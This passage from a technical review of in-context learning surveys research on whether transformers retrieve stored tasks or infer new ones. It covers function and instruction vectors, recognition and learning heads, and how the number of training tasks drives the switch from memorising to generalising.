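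The minor tasks show that a task can be in the support without the model retrieving it. They were in the training data, and so in the support, yet the models treated them much like novel tasks. Suppressing the major tasks' vectors did little harm to performance on the minor tasks in the middle layers, while suppressing context statistics did a lot.

Whether a model memorises a task seems to depend mainly on how much data it sees for that task. As Yan and colleagues added minor tasks, their models switched from retrieval to learning. Each minor task was also getting a smaller share of the training data, so the models might have switched because they had too little data per task or because they had no capacity for more tasks. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained Markov-chain models of different widths (the number of values in the internal state). The narrowest, with 32 values,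 switched at about 32 minor tasks, and the widest, with 512, at about 390, so extra capacity delayed the switch but didn't prevent it. When the researchers instead kept the data per minor task constant, the model stayed in retrieval mode with 4, 16, 64 and 256 minor tasks.

They conclude that data per task drives the switch, and that capacity only changes when it happens. The evidence is good up to 256 tasks, although the preference for retrieval was weaker at 256 than at 64. They couldn't keep the data per task constant with 1,024 tasks, because the minor tasks would have needed more than the whole training set. When they gave the minor tasks 80% of the training set, which was half the earlier amount per task, the model switched. That run changed both the number of tasks and the data per task, so the number of tasks may also matter.

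### Similar geometry in pretrained models

Yan and colleagues looked for the same arrangement in 12 pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They paired each of 12 ordinary word tasks, including antonyms and English-to-French translation, with an unnatural variant. Some variants changed the input, for example by repeating it ("run" → "runrun"). Others had the model spell the usual answer backwards or write it with digits in place of letters.

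For ordinary tasks, the vectors accounted for a good part of the variation in the middle layers, between 51% and 67% in 11 of the models. The state identified the task no better than chance after one demonstration, but after four, its largest coefficient corresponded to the correct task out of five at least 97% of the time. For the unnatural variants, the same vectors accounted for at most 12% of the variation.

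Gemma-3-4B was the exception, with 70% for ordinary tasks and 41% for the variants. Its scores are hard to compare with those of the other models, because ordinary prose with no task in it also scored 38%, against about zero in the others. Much of the overlap may therefore come from something that is present in Gemma's states regardless of the text. Gemma was the only model in the set that also handles images, but Yan and colleagues don't offer an explanation.

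This part of the work is observational, since nobody suppressed either subspace in a pretrained model to see which tasks it then did worse on. The variants' low scores show that the states lie outside the subspace for 12 particular tasks, and plain prose scored about as low. A model might have stored "repeat the word" as another function whose vector wasn't among the 12. It might also produce a backwards answer by composing two stored functions. The geometry is what we would expect under the mixture view, but it doesn't show that these models work anything out from the context.

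It is also unclear how much of ordinary language fits the scheme, because natural text has long-range structure. Yan and colleagues tested a small transformer on strings of balanced brackets, which also have long-range structure, hidden among random symbols. The model tracked the whole bracket sequence, and its state didn't settle into a task vector plus the latest symbols.

### Recognition heads and learning heads

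Causal evidence from larger models concerns a different division. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) studied six open models with 3 to 34 billion weights on seven classification datasets, with eight demonstrations per prompt. They scored every attention head on two measures that depend on how a model turns its final state into a word.

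For each token in its vocabulary, a model has an output vector. The more the final state points along that vector, the more probable the token. In a sentiment task, the vectors for "positive" and "negative" span a plane. A recognition head writes mostly within this plane, which pulls the state towards it, much like a projection, and away from unrelated words such as "banana". A learning head rotates the state within the plane, towards one label and away from the other.

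Yang and colleagues disabled the top 3% of each kind of head and measured accuracy and the share of answers that belonged to the label set. Without the recognition heads, that share fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed with it. Without the learning heads, the model still usually answered "positive" or "negative" but chose badly between them. Accuracy fell by about 30%, while the share of valid labels fell by only about 10%.

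Recognition heads also attend more to the labels in the demonstrations, while learning heads concentrate on the query. When the experimenters scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, which made the mapping impossible to learn, disabling the learning heads made little further difference. Induction heads, the copying components, were much more like recognition heads than learning heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average around the top 20% for recognition but only around the top 50% for learning. This makes sense because copying earlier labels helps to keep the answer within the label set but doesn't necessarily pick the right label.

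These results do not prove that language models have separate parts for retrieval and induction. "Task recognition" here means finding the set of possible labels, which is much less than retrieving a whole function. The function also has to map each review to "positive" or "negative", and the model surely acquired most of that mapping for film reviews in pretraining. A "learning" head that reads the query and turns the state towards "positive" may therefore be carrying out a retrieved function. Pan and colleagues used "recognition" more broadly, to include applying what the model had already learned about the task.

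Another result supports the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues found that disabling the learning heads hurt performance about as much with arbitrary labels as with ordinary ones. The model needed these heads whether or not the pairing was new, which would be odd if they served only to learn new functions.

The division also depends on the task having a small set of labels. When the task was to write a short positive or negative film review, adding the output of learning heads to a run without demonstrations (a technique closely related to function vectors) improved the reviews more than adding the output of recognition heads. For classification, adding the output of recognition heads helped more. Most task descriptions are closer to the review case because they have no short list of permitted answers, as with "give the antonym of each word".

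### Three claims called "mixture"

"Mixture" can mean that a model uses different processes in different contexts. It might retrieve a function for "give the antonym" and work one out for the wug task. If so, disabling retrieval should severely impair performance on antonyms but not on the wug task. The double dissociation in small transformers supports this claim directly, at least for dice, Markov chains and linear functions. For those models, tasks were unusually sharply divided into three very common ones and everything else, whereas in ordinary text some tasks appear constantly, others are extremely rare, and many fall in between. A language model may not divide those intermediate tasks so neatly between retrieval and induction.

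A stronger claim is that both processes contribute to a single response. For a new die, the chance of a six might be 0.5 according to a memorised task and 0.3 according to a tally, and the model would answer 0.4. Disabling either process should then change the answer but still leave a sensible one. Lin and Lee's ideal predictor blends in this way, since its formula always contains both the weights and the shifts. There is less evidence that trained models do. Some of Yan and colleagues' models made predictions about equally close to the two modes, which might come from a blend or from a crude method that resembles neither.

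Two other things look like this kind of blending. First, a model may average several stored functions, as the dice model does inside its triangle, but this involves only retrieval. Yan and colleagues saw such averaging in Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) when they mixed first-person statements from two personas, a psychopath and someone interested in science. The coefficient for the psychopath rose almost in line with that persona's share of the statements. Second, averages over many prompts can look like blending even when the individual answers are not blends. With four demonstrations, GPT-4 gave the ordinary sum about half the time and the sum plus one 40% of the time, but none of those answers combined the two.

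The remaining claim is that different processes handle different stages of one response. If so, disabling an early stage should disrupt everything that depends on it, and disabling a later stage should leave the early result visible. Off-by-one addition fits this well, since Gemma-2 still gave the ordinary sum when Ye and colleagues disabled the heads that supply the shift. A model probably labels reviews "1" and "0" in a similar way, first identifying the sentiment, which is familiar, and then converting it to an unfamiliar symbol.

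The recognition and learning heads also divide a response between them. The recognition heads restrict the model to the possible labels, and the learning heads choose among them. Yang and colleagues found the recognition heads in significantly deeper layers than the learning heads. Contrary to what one might expect, then, much of the choosing seems to happen before the model has finished restricting itself to the label set.

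The claim about stages may be the most useful of the three for task descriptions. If a model does the wug task by applying a general procedure learned in training to the endings in the prompt, each step might be either retrieval or induction, but the response as a whole can't be classified as just one.

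## Whether descriptions work the way examples do

Most of the evidence for every view comes from demonstrations. Function induction heads fetch "+1" from the answers to earlier sums, and the separate subspaces for retrieval and learning were found in small transformers that saw only sequences of examples. A description such as "Give the antonym of each word" contains neither answers nor examples. If a model ends up in the same internal state whether someone describes a task or demonstrates it, then findings about demonstrations carry over to descriptions. Otherwise, much of the evidence is about a related but different question.

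A model may answer "cold" to "hot" both after an instruction to give the opposite and after pairs such as "big → small", yet compute the answer differently, so identical answers don't show that descriptions work the way examples do. The model might build the same state with different components, or build different states that start the same later computation. Researchers have mostly compared the states and the attention heads that produce them.

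### How to extract a function vector

Two groups worked out methods for capturing such a state in 2023, both using demonstrations. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the answer is "Yellow". They proposed that the model T first compresses the demonstrations S into a single vector θ(S), and then needs only that vector and the input x:

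T([S, x]) = f(x; θ(S))

An ordinary run can't test this, because the final arrow has access to both the demonstrations and the input. Hendel and colleagues therefore used two runs:

1. They ran the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy input, "Plum →", and saved the state at the last arrow in a middle layer. This is θ, which can't contain anything about corn.
2. They ran the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrote the arrow's state in the same layer with θ.

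The second prompt has no demonstrations, so information about the task can come only from the vector θ. Across 18 simple tasks, models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with demonstrations. Without θ, they reached only 10–20%. The models usually followed θ even when the prompt conflicted with it. When the demonstrations gave the next letter of the alphabet but θ came from a capitalisation task, the model capitalised the letter 77% of the time.

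Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry this information. For a task t, they averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts with correct demonstrations. They then shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, so that "hot" might be paired with "small", and ran the model again with one head's output replaced by its average from the correct prompts. A head scored highly if this made the right answer more probable. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads:

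v_t = Σ ā_t(h), over the selected heads h

For GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and 448 attention heads, a vector built from ten heads was enough. Adding it to a prompt that contained only the input raised the model's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. For Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only inputs that the models got right with ten demonstrations. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary prose. GPT-J completed 'The word "x" means', with a real word in place of x, with the antonym 55% of the time when the vector was added, compared with 1.5% without it.

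Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a procedure in the layers that follow, much as a function's name does in a computer program, rather than performing the task itself. For antonyms, this is close to the retrieval view.

Wang and colleagues found that a model forms a function vector from demonstrations by roughly adding up weighted parts from the individual examples. A description has no examples to weigh, so a model that forms a function vector from one must do so in some other way.

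### Function vectors from instructions

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the method of Todd and colleagues to instructions. The main difficulty was finding an uninformative prompt for comparison, because an instruction such as "Create an opposing term" has no answers to shuffle. They replaced the instruction with unrelated tokens, a fragment of Wikipedia text such as "In normal gas exchange", or an instruction for another task, such as "Change to past state". Each replacement matched the original in length and in the probability the model assigned it. They then scored the heads as before, picked the top 20, and added the resulting vector about a third of the way through the network.

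The tests covered about 50 simple tasks and 12 models with 1 to 8 billion weights. In the best models, the instruction vectors raised accuracy on bare inputs from below 20% to above 50%. Descriptions, like examples, can therefore produce a compact state that makes the model perform the task. The method worked poorly on the base version of Llama 3.1 (8 billion), which has not been instruction-tuned, apparently because the layer chosen by the one-third rule didn't suit it.

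The models did considerably better when they had the instructions themselves. Davidson and colleagues measured this with the five best instructions for each model and task:

| Model | Input alone | With an instruction | With ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion), base | 15% | 71% | 75% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion), tuned | 11% | 83% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), base | 13% | 77% | 82% |
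| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), tuned | 8% | 85% | 85% |
| OLMo 2 (7 billion), base | 17% | 82% | 73% |
| OLMo 2 (7 billion), tuned | 15% | 84% | 77% |

Instructions and demonstrations lead to nearly the same accuracy on these tasks, but the attention heads that matter most for each are mostly different. Of the top 20 heads for each kind of prompt, only seven were shared in the Llama models with 3 billion weights and only four in those with 8 billion. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt engage different but partly overlapping mechanisms.

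The overlap is small, but at least ten times what chance would produce. The smaller Llama models have 672 heads and the larger ones 1,024, so two random sets of 20 would share less than one head on average. The heads that mattered for instructions also had weaker individual effects than those for demonstrations, which suggests that the effect of instructions is spread over more heads. If so, a cut-off at 20 is rather arbitrary for instructions, and some heads that matter for both may fall just below it.

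Davidson and colleagues also selected heads with one kind of prompt, instructions or demonstrations, and recorded their outputs with the other. Accuracy dropped either way, but usually less when they selected heads with instructions and recorded their outputs on demonstrations. The instruction heads seem to play a minor part in handling demonstrations, while the main demonstration heads seem less useful for instructions.

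Adding both vectors at once usually worked better than adding either one, as we would expect if each carried something the other lacked. In a control experiment, however, adding the same vector twice sometimes did about as well as adding both, so part of the benefit comes simply from a stronger intervention. This was less common when the researchers tested the vectors on the other kind of prompt or added them at the best layer for each model. The two vectors may carry some complementary information, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

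### What instruction tuning adds

Instruction vectors worked better in tuned models, whereas demonstration vectors also worked well before tuning. In OLMo 2, whose developers released a version from each training stage, instruction vectors improved after supervised fine-tuning on example responses and again after preference optimisation, which trains a model towards responses that people or other models rate higher. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference.

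In three families of models, Davidson and colleagues also added vectors from the tuned version to the base version. This raised the base model's accuracy almost to the level that the same vectors produced in the tuned model. So those base models could already do the tasks once they were in the right state, and tuning had mainly changed how an instruction produces that state. This agrees with the evidence that models can learn to follow instructions without being trained on them. In the distilled Llama 3.2 models, though, the transferred vectors had little effect or slightly reduced accuracy.

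Davidson and colleagues suggest that learning from demonstrations is more basic to language models and that inferring a task from instructions requires tuning. Their accuracy figures support this only in part. Tuning helped the Llama models more with instructions than with demonstrations, but base OLMo 2 scored 82% with instructions, only two points below the tuned version and well above its own score with demonstrations. Yet its instruction vectors were less effective than the tuned model's. A model may therefore be able to follow a description even if its instruction vector is weak, possibly because it spreads the information over more components than the method collects.

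### How much a difference in heads means

Two sets of demonstrations can also produce very different vectors. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, presented seven relations, including antonyms, as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. In four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion weights, the function vector from open questions was nearly at right angles to the one from multiple-choice questions for the same relation. In Llama 3.1 (70 billion), vectors from the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction.

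The vectors encoded the format of the examples as well as the task. The researchers added antonym vectors to a prompt that ended with "salty". The vector from English questions mostly raised the probability of "sweet", the one from French questions raised that of pieces of French words, and the one from multiple-choice questions raised that of an opening bracket. If changing the format of the examples changes the vector this much, replacing the examples with an instruction could also change it, even if the model treats the task itself the same way.

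Opiełka and colleagues did find a more abstract representation of the task. They selected heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation across formats, and summed those outputs into what they call a concept vector. For antonyms, the concept vectors from all three formats favoured "sweet". Almost none of these heads were among the ones that produce function vectors. Their outputs also had little effect on a prompt that contained no trace of the task, and only strengthened a relation that the prompt already showed. A model can thus represent "antonym" abstractly without that representation being the main cause of its answers. These experiments used no instructions, so it is still unknown whether a description activates the same heads.

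Which heads are found also depends on the method used to select them. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compared Todd and colleagues' selection method with another on the same kind of prompt. In Gemma-2 with 2 billion weights, the two methods selected largely different heads, and neither was consistently better. On antonyms, the best result came from combining one method's heads with the other's way of constructing the vector. Since two reasonable methods can select such different heads for demonstrations alone, a low overlap between the heads found for demonstrations and those found for instructions can't prove that the mechanisms are separate.

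*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found much more overlap between examples and instructions by using a different criterion, selecting heads whose outputs correspond to words describing the task. One head in the tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion) writes words related to "cities" into the model's state when the task is to name a country's capital, whether the prompt uses examples or an instruction. When the task is to name a product's maker, the same head writes words related to "companies". On average, the two kinds of prompt shared 73% of such heads. Davidson and colleagues had found four shared heads out of 20 in the same model. The results are compatible if the model identifies the task with many of the same heads for both kinds of prompt, but acts on it with other heads that depend more on the prompt's form.

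Models that also take images provide further evidence of sharing. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, tested tasks such as naming the capital of a country shown in a picture. In the model Idefics2, a vector from a written instruction worked about as well as one from five text examples, and the average of the two vectors beat the example vector by 18%. This is better evidence than Davidson and colleagues' sums that instructions and examples can complement each other, because averaging, unlike adding, doesn't strengthen the intervention. Luo and colleagues suggest that the instruction defines the task in general while the examples clarify the form of the answer. The gain might also come just from averaging out some of the peculiarities of the five examples.

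They also say that instructions and examples produce similar vectors. Their clearest illustration of this compares text examples with image examples, whose vectors cluster by task. For instructions, the evidence is mainly that the vectors have similar effects.

Based on these findings, descriptions and demonstrations seem to share some representation of the task, and to differ more in how the model arrives at that representation. This difference matters more than the overlap for the dispute between retrieval and induction, because under both views the model has a state representing the task by the time it answers.

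### The state at the end of an instruction

A function vector comes from the last token of the prompt, after the model has processed both the description and the input. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) looked at an earlier token, the punctuation mark that ends the instruction, to find out whether a model summarises the instruction before it reaches the input or works on both together.

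One study used OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and paired tasks that had the same inputs, such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym" and "Given an adjective, state its comparative form". The researchers ran the model on the full prompt and saved its internal state at the end of the instruction. They then ran it on a prompt in which a single filler token replaced the instruction, and overwrote the filler's state with the saved one. If the right answer moved up the model's ranking of possible next tokens, the saved state must have contained usable information about the task.

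The answer did move up, especially with certain combinations of layers. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call these states instruction vectors. By design, information in these models flows only from earlier to later tokens, so a state at the end of the instruction cannot depend on the input that follows. The discovery is that a single position holds enough information about the task to steer what the model does later.

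The instruction vectors in different layers worked better together than separately. Write f(i) for the improvement from overwriting layer i. For two layers i and j, the researchers found that

f(i and j) ≥ f(i) + f(j)

Bigoulaeva and colleagues measured improvement by reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top answer, 1/2 for the second and so on. If the right answer starts in tenth place, overwriting layer 3 might move it to eighth and overwriting layer 7 might move it to fifth, improvements of 0.025 and 0.1. Overwriting both might move it to second, an improvement of 0.4, which is more than three times the sum. They saw the same pattern in the model's raw scores for the answer, which matters because reciprocal rank exaggerates changes near the top and could produce such a result by itself.

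This finding poses a difficulty for the search for function vectors, which scores heads one at a time. A head that helps only in combination with others will look unimportant. This may partly explain why Davidson and colleagues found weaker effects for individual heads with instructions. However, nobody has shown that the heads at the end of the prompt interact in the same way as the layers at the end of the instruction.

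### Instruction vectors as circuit selectors

To find out how the model uses an instruction vector, Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced routes from each token to the output in the models with 1 billion weights. They followed each head's strongest attention link and kept the routes that placed the right answer among the top 100 tokens. Many of these routes began at the end of the instruction. One exception was "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." Most of its routes began at the first full stop, where the task is already clear and only the answer format is missing.

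Bigoulaeva and colleagues then compared which heads lay on the routes for different tasks. In the earliest layers, the active heads were nearly the same whether the model had to give an antonym, a comparative or an animal's colour, but they differed in later layers. The researchers conclude that a common process turns instructions into vectors, and that each vector then selects the later circuit for its task. They call instruction vectors "circuit selectors".

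The idea that instruction vectors select the later heads is an interpretation, because the tracing observed the model without changing it. The later heads would also differ between tasks if they were simply reacting to the different answers the model was forming. The comparison between tasks relied on inspecting maps of head activity. The paper's similarity scores measure whether the active heads for one task stay the same when the tracing includes more routes, not whether they differ between tasks. A stronger test would swap the instruction vectors of two tasks and check whether the later heads switch too.

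*Weight Patching* (2026) supports a looser version of the idea. It studied six kinds of instruction about the form of a response, such as writing in capital letters. All six showed the same general organisation: some components formed a signal from the instruction, others routed the signal and others acted on it. The particular neurons differed to some extent. Restoring the neurons identified for one instruction usually helped most with that instruction, but it also helped somewhat with others. An instruction therefore seems to select among circuits that share parts, rather than among separate circuits.

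Bigoulaeva and colleagues also found instruction vectors in base models. A simple classifier could identify the described task from these vectors with over 98% accuracy on reworded instructions, both before and after tuning. They conclude that pretraining is enough for a model to form the summaries, but that tuning is essential for the summaries to select circuits. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. On antonyms, for example, the most effective combinations of layers usually included one of the last two layers in the tuned models but one of the first two in the base model. This shows that the models use the summary differently after tuning, not that a base model can't use it. The high score of the larger base OLMo 2 on Davidson and colleagues' instructions suggests that some base models can.

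### Early summaries and just-in-time vectors

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They extracted task vectors as Hendel and colleagues did, but from several positions in question-and-answer prompts. In Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, the vector generally worked only when it came from the last colon, just before the answer. Vectors from the other markers, such as the "Q" before a question, had almost no effect on most tasks.

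The model's state at those positions still contained information about the task. After one complete example, a simple classifier could use the state at almost any marker to identify which of 14 tasks the prompt showed. Li and colleagues distinguish this lasting but inactive sensitivity to the task from a "just-in-time" representation that can make the model perform it. When a prompt demonstrated a sequence of different tasks on different words, the vector at the colon made the model perform only the first task. The representations of later tasks formed at the commas before their answers.

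Li and colleagues tested only demonstrations and Bigoulaeva and colleagues only instructions, which explains much of the apparent conflict between their results. A model could also summarise an instruction early, then move what it needs to the final token just before answering. Davidson and colleagues' results fit this, because they extracted working instruction vectors from the final token. The model would then represent a description both early and just before answering, though none of these experiments traced the same information from the early representation to the later one.

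The "Q" that introduces a new question comes after all the demonstrations and before the new input, so it is the closest equivalent to the end of an instruction. If a state at the end of an instruction can make the model perform a task but a state at the "Q" can't, then descriptions and examples work differently at this point. A natural explanation would be that an instruction is complete when it ends, whereas more examples could always follow.

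Li and colleagues used a stricter test than Bigoulaeva and colleagues, though. They overwrote one layer and counted only exact answers, while Bigoulaeva and colleagues counted any rise in the answer's rank and got their best results by overwriting two or more layers. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, a single-layer test might well miss a state that is spread over several layers. Until someone applies the same test to both kinds of prompt in one model, the findings are better read as compatible than as evidence of a fundamental difference.

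### Familiar tasks and new descriptions

Selecting a circuit is what the retrieval view would predict for "Give the antonym of each word". On this view, early layers identify the task, a compact state represents it, and later layers apply a mapping already in the weights. The transfer of instruction vectors from tuned to base models also supports this view, because a vector couldn't make a base model use an ability it lacked.

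The instruction experiments all used simple, familiar tasks. Bigoulaeva and colleagues deliberately chose simple instructions, and the tasks of Davidson and colleagues included translation, plurals and picking an item from a list. Davidson and colleagues needed 20 successful answers for each of the five instructions to compute a vector, so they left out any task at which a model failed too often. This made familiar tasks more likely to be included. The experiments were therefore unlikely to show a model working out a new function, because it had almost certainly seen the tasks many times.

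A new description might also select a circuit, but the result would not necessarily be retrieval. For "the antonym, spelled backwards", the state at the end of the instruction could select two circuits and the order to use them in, which would be composition. For the wug task, it could select a general procedure for applying stated rules, and the endings "-or" and "-nak" would then have to come from the prompt.

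The method of Bigoulaeva and colleagues could show where the endings come from. An experimenter would save the model's state at the end of the wug instruction, patch it into a run that contains only "wug", and check whether the model still writes "wug-or-nak". If it did, the saved state would contain the invented endings as well as the procedure. If it didn't, the model might need to attend to the definitions while it answers, so that no single state represents the whole function. Li and colleagues found something similar when models learned counting tasks from examples, such as counting how many of three words are fruits. A single vector recovered less than half of the accuracy the models reached with the examples.

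## What decides which process runs

Yan and colleagues' small transformers retrieved common tasks and worked out unfamiliar ones, so a single model can use different processes in different contexts. Training determines which processes a model has available, and the prompt affects which it uses. In small models, experimenters can control training precisely by choosing how many tasks to include. To study the effect of prompts, they usually ask a language model for something that conflicts with its usual behaviour.

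### The number of training tasks

Garg and colleagues found that a transformer trained on only 10,000 linear functions could fit new ones. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of training tasks to find out how many are needed. Each task was a linear function of eight inputs with noisy outputs, and each prompt contained up to 16 examples. The paper compared the trained models with two ideal predictors.

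The memorising predictor assumes that the prompt comes from one of the training tasks. It averages the coefficients of those tasks, giving more weight to the ones that fit the examples better:

ŵ = Σ_i p_i w_i, where p_i ∝ exp(−E_i / 2σ²)

Here w_i stands for the coefficients of training task i, E_i is that task's total squared error on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The generalising predictor assumes only that the coefficients come from the same bell-shaped distribution as those of the training tasks. This makes it equivalent to ridge regression, which fits the examples while pulling the coefficients slightly towards zero. With a single input, the formula is

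ŵ = Σ xy / (Σ x² + σ²)

Suppose training contained two tasks, with slopes of −1 and 2, and the prompt shows a new task with a slope of 1. Let the noise variance be 0.25 and every example be x = 1, y = 1. After one example, the memorising predictor gives odds of about 400 to 1 for a slope of 2 over a slope of −1, and further examples increase those odds. The generalising predictor estimates the slope as 0.80 after one example, 0.94 after four and 0.98 after 16.

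With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising predictor, which is optimal for those tasks but poor on new ones. With more tasks, they came closer to ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by training models for longer on the same list of tasks. In a model with eight layers, the threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, extra training helped the model memorise the tasks. Above it, extra training made the model more like ridge regression, although memorising would have given a lower training error. In a smaller model with four layers, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

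A model above the threshold doesn't seem to be just interpolating between stored tasks. Raventós and colleagues built a version of the memorising predictor that replaced each training task with a spread of similar ones, and chose the width of the spread that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better. When the number of inputs rose from eight to 32, the threshold rose only from about 16,000 tasks to about 66,000, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible functions grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

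But a large number of training tasks is not enough if the tasks are all alike. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified transformer trained on several groups of linear functions. Suppose one group uses only the first and second inputs, and another uses only the second and third. The trained model can handle a function that uses the first and third, a combination absent from training, but not one that depends on a fourth input. The paper proves this for a single layer of linear attention and reports similar behaviour in a GPT-2 model.

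### Four regimes in one small network

Two studies from 2026 examine the same switch in Markov chains. *A Unified Perspective on Task Retrieval and Learning in In-Context Learning*, a theoretical paper at the ICML conference, explains why a switch should happen. When training contains few chains, the best strategy is to retrieve the one that fits the prompt, and the error falls exponentially as the prompt gets longer. When training contains many chains, almost any prompt will resemble some of them, so a predictor that has memorised them gives nearly the same answers as one that counts which symbols have followed which. Counting also takes less capacity, so a network of limited size may favour it.

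Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on 8 to 1,024 chains, each with ten symbols. They found the four regimes that *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) had reported. The regimes differ in whether the network memorises or generalises, and in whether it uses the frequencies of single symbols or of neighbouring pairs.

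| Regime | How the network predicts | Main attention pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising, single symbols | Counts how often each symbol has occurred | First layer averages over the sequence |
| Memorising, single symbols | Uses those counts to identify a training chain, then applies its stored probabilities | First layer averages over the sequence |
| Generalising, pairs | Counts what has followed the current symbol | First layer looks one symbol back, second finds earlier cases of the current symbol |
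| Memorising, pairs | Uses pairs to identify a training chain, then applies its stored probabilities | First layer looks one symbol back, second averages over the sequence |

The two single-symbol regimes share an attention pattern and differ mainly in what the feed-forward layers do with the result. In the regime that generalises from pairs, the two attention layers form an induction head. In the one that memorises from pairs, the second layer's average serves as a task vector. When Gibson and colleagues patched this vector from a sequence generated by one chain into a sequence generated by another, the network predicted with the first chain's probabilities, which is direct causal evidence of retrieval.

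The same averaging circuit can also generalise. Gibson and colleagues prevented an induction head from forming by forcing the second attention layer to average over the whole sequence. The network still learned to predict new chains when it was wide enough and its training was diverse enough. Finding a task vector in a language model therefore does not by itself show that the model is retrieving a stored function.

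### Why generalisation can appear and then fade

All these networks began by counting single symbols. With fewer than about 94 training chains, they went on to memorise them. With more than that, they abruptly formed an induction head and could predict new chains, but in an intermediate range they later memorised the training chains and got worse at new ones. Gibson and colleagues estimate that a network trained on more than about 7,000 chains would keep generalising indefinitely, but they extrapolated this figure from a fitted curve.

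Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to a race between forming an induction head and memorising the chains. An induction head takes about the same number of training steps to form however many chains there are, but memorising more chains takes longer. To test this, they slowed the learning of the induction head without changing the network's architecture, and the threshold roughly doubled. Speeding up memorisation by giving the network the identity of each chain raised the threshold about tenfold. Chance also matters near the threshold. Of 64 networks trained on the same distribution with 94 chains, some soon began to generalise and others still hadn't after 50,000 steps.

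The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. To memorise, a network has to store every chain and recover the right probabilities from the task vector. In a simplified version of the circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that reads the task vector cut the threshold by a factor of ten.

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derived the order of events from the data alone, for a task equivalent to predicting rolls of loaded dice. The best rule for an unknown die adds one to the count of each face. If a six-sided die has shown three sixes in ten rolls, the estimated probability of another six is (3 + 1) / (10 + 6) = 0.25. The same rule works for every die, so learning it takes the same amount of data however many dice there are.

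Memorising requires separate numbers for each die. With D dice, K faces and R training rolls in total, the predicted error from not yet knowing those numbers is about

D(K − 1) / 2R

For 1,000 six-sided dice, this error is 0.025 after 100,000 rolls and 0.0025 after a million. Reaching the same error with 10,000 dice takes ten times as many rolls. With enough dice, a network will therefore learn to count first and specialise in the training dice later. Small transformers followed the predicted schedule closely, although the theory has no adjustable constants.

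### Accuracy against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, interpret the switch as a trade between accuracy and complexity. They treat training as if it weighed the memorising predictor against the generalising one:

log odds of memorising = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔC

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's error is on the training tasks. ΔC is how much more complex that predictor is, and γ and α are constants fitted to the results. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The memorising predictor needs a list of all the training tasks, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks.

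Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the odds favour the simpler, generalising predictor. The memorising predictor's advantage in accuracy then accumulates until it outweighs its extra complexity. If α is 0.5, γΔL is 0.1 and ΔC is 20, the odds become even when 0.1 × √N = 20, which is after 40,000 steps. Doubling ΔC to 40 moves that point to 160,000 steps, so the generalising phase lasts four times as long. In the paper's experiments with dice-like data, the time until the switch did grow faster than the number of tasks.

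According to the theory, the network's output is an average of the two predictors, weighted by these odds. With three constants fitted for each setting, the theory accounted for an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions on linear regression, and it did about as well on the dice-like task. Wider networks memorised more, which the theory represents as a smaller penalty for complexity.

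"Rational" here means only that the outcome is a good trade-off under the assumed limits. The theory describes a network's behaviour on its training tasks without reference to its weights, so it can't identify which circuits produce that behaviour. Gibson and colleagues' timing experiment also suggests that accuracy and complexity aren't the only factors, because slowing the induction head moved the threshold without changing either predictor's accuracy or complexity.

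Wurgaft and colleagues also disagree with Raventós and colleagues about the effect of longer training on many tasks. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller model for four times as long and found that it kept moving towards the generalising predictor when the number of tasks was above the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorisation even with many tasks. Gibson and colleagues propose an upper threshold set by capacity. This could explain both results if the two groups' models lay on different sides of it, but nobody has tested this directly.

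### Competition in language models

Wang and colleagues measured how far task recognition and task learning compete by running Pan and colleagues' label tests on up to 17 saved versions of each language model, from different points in pretraining. They counted an interval between two versions as competitive if one score rose and the other fell, each by more than one percentage point. In some models, more than half of the intervals were competitive.

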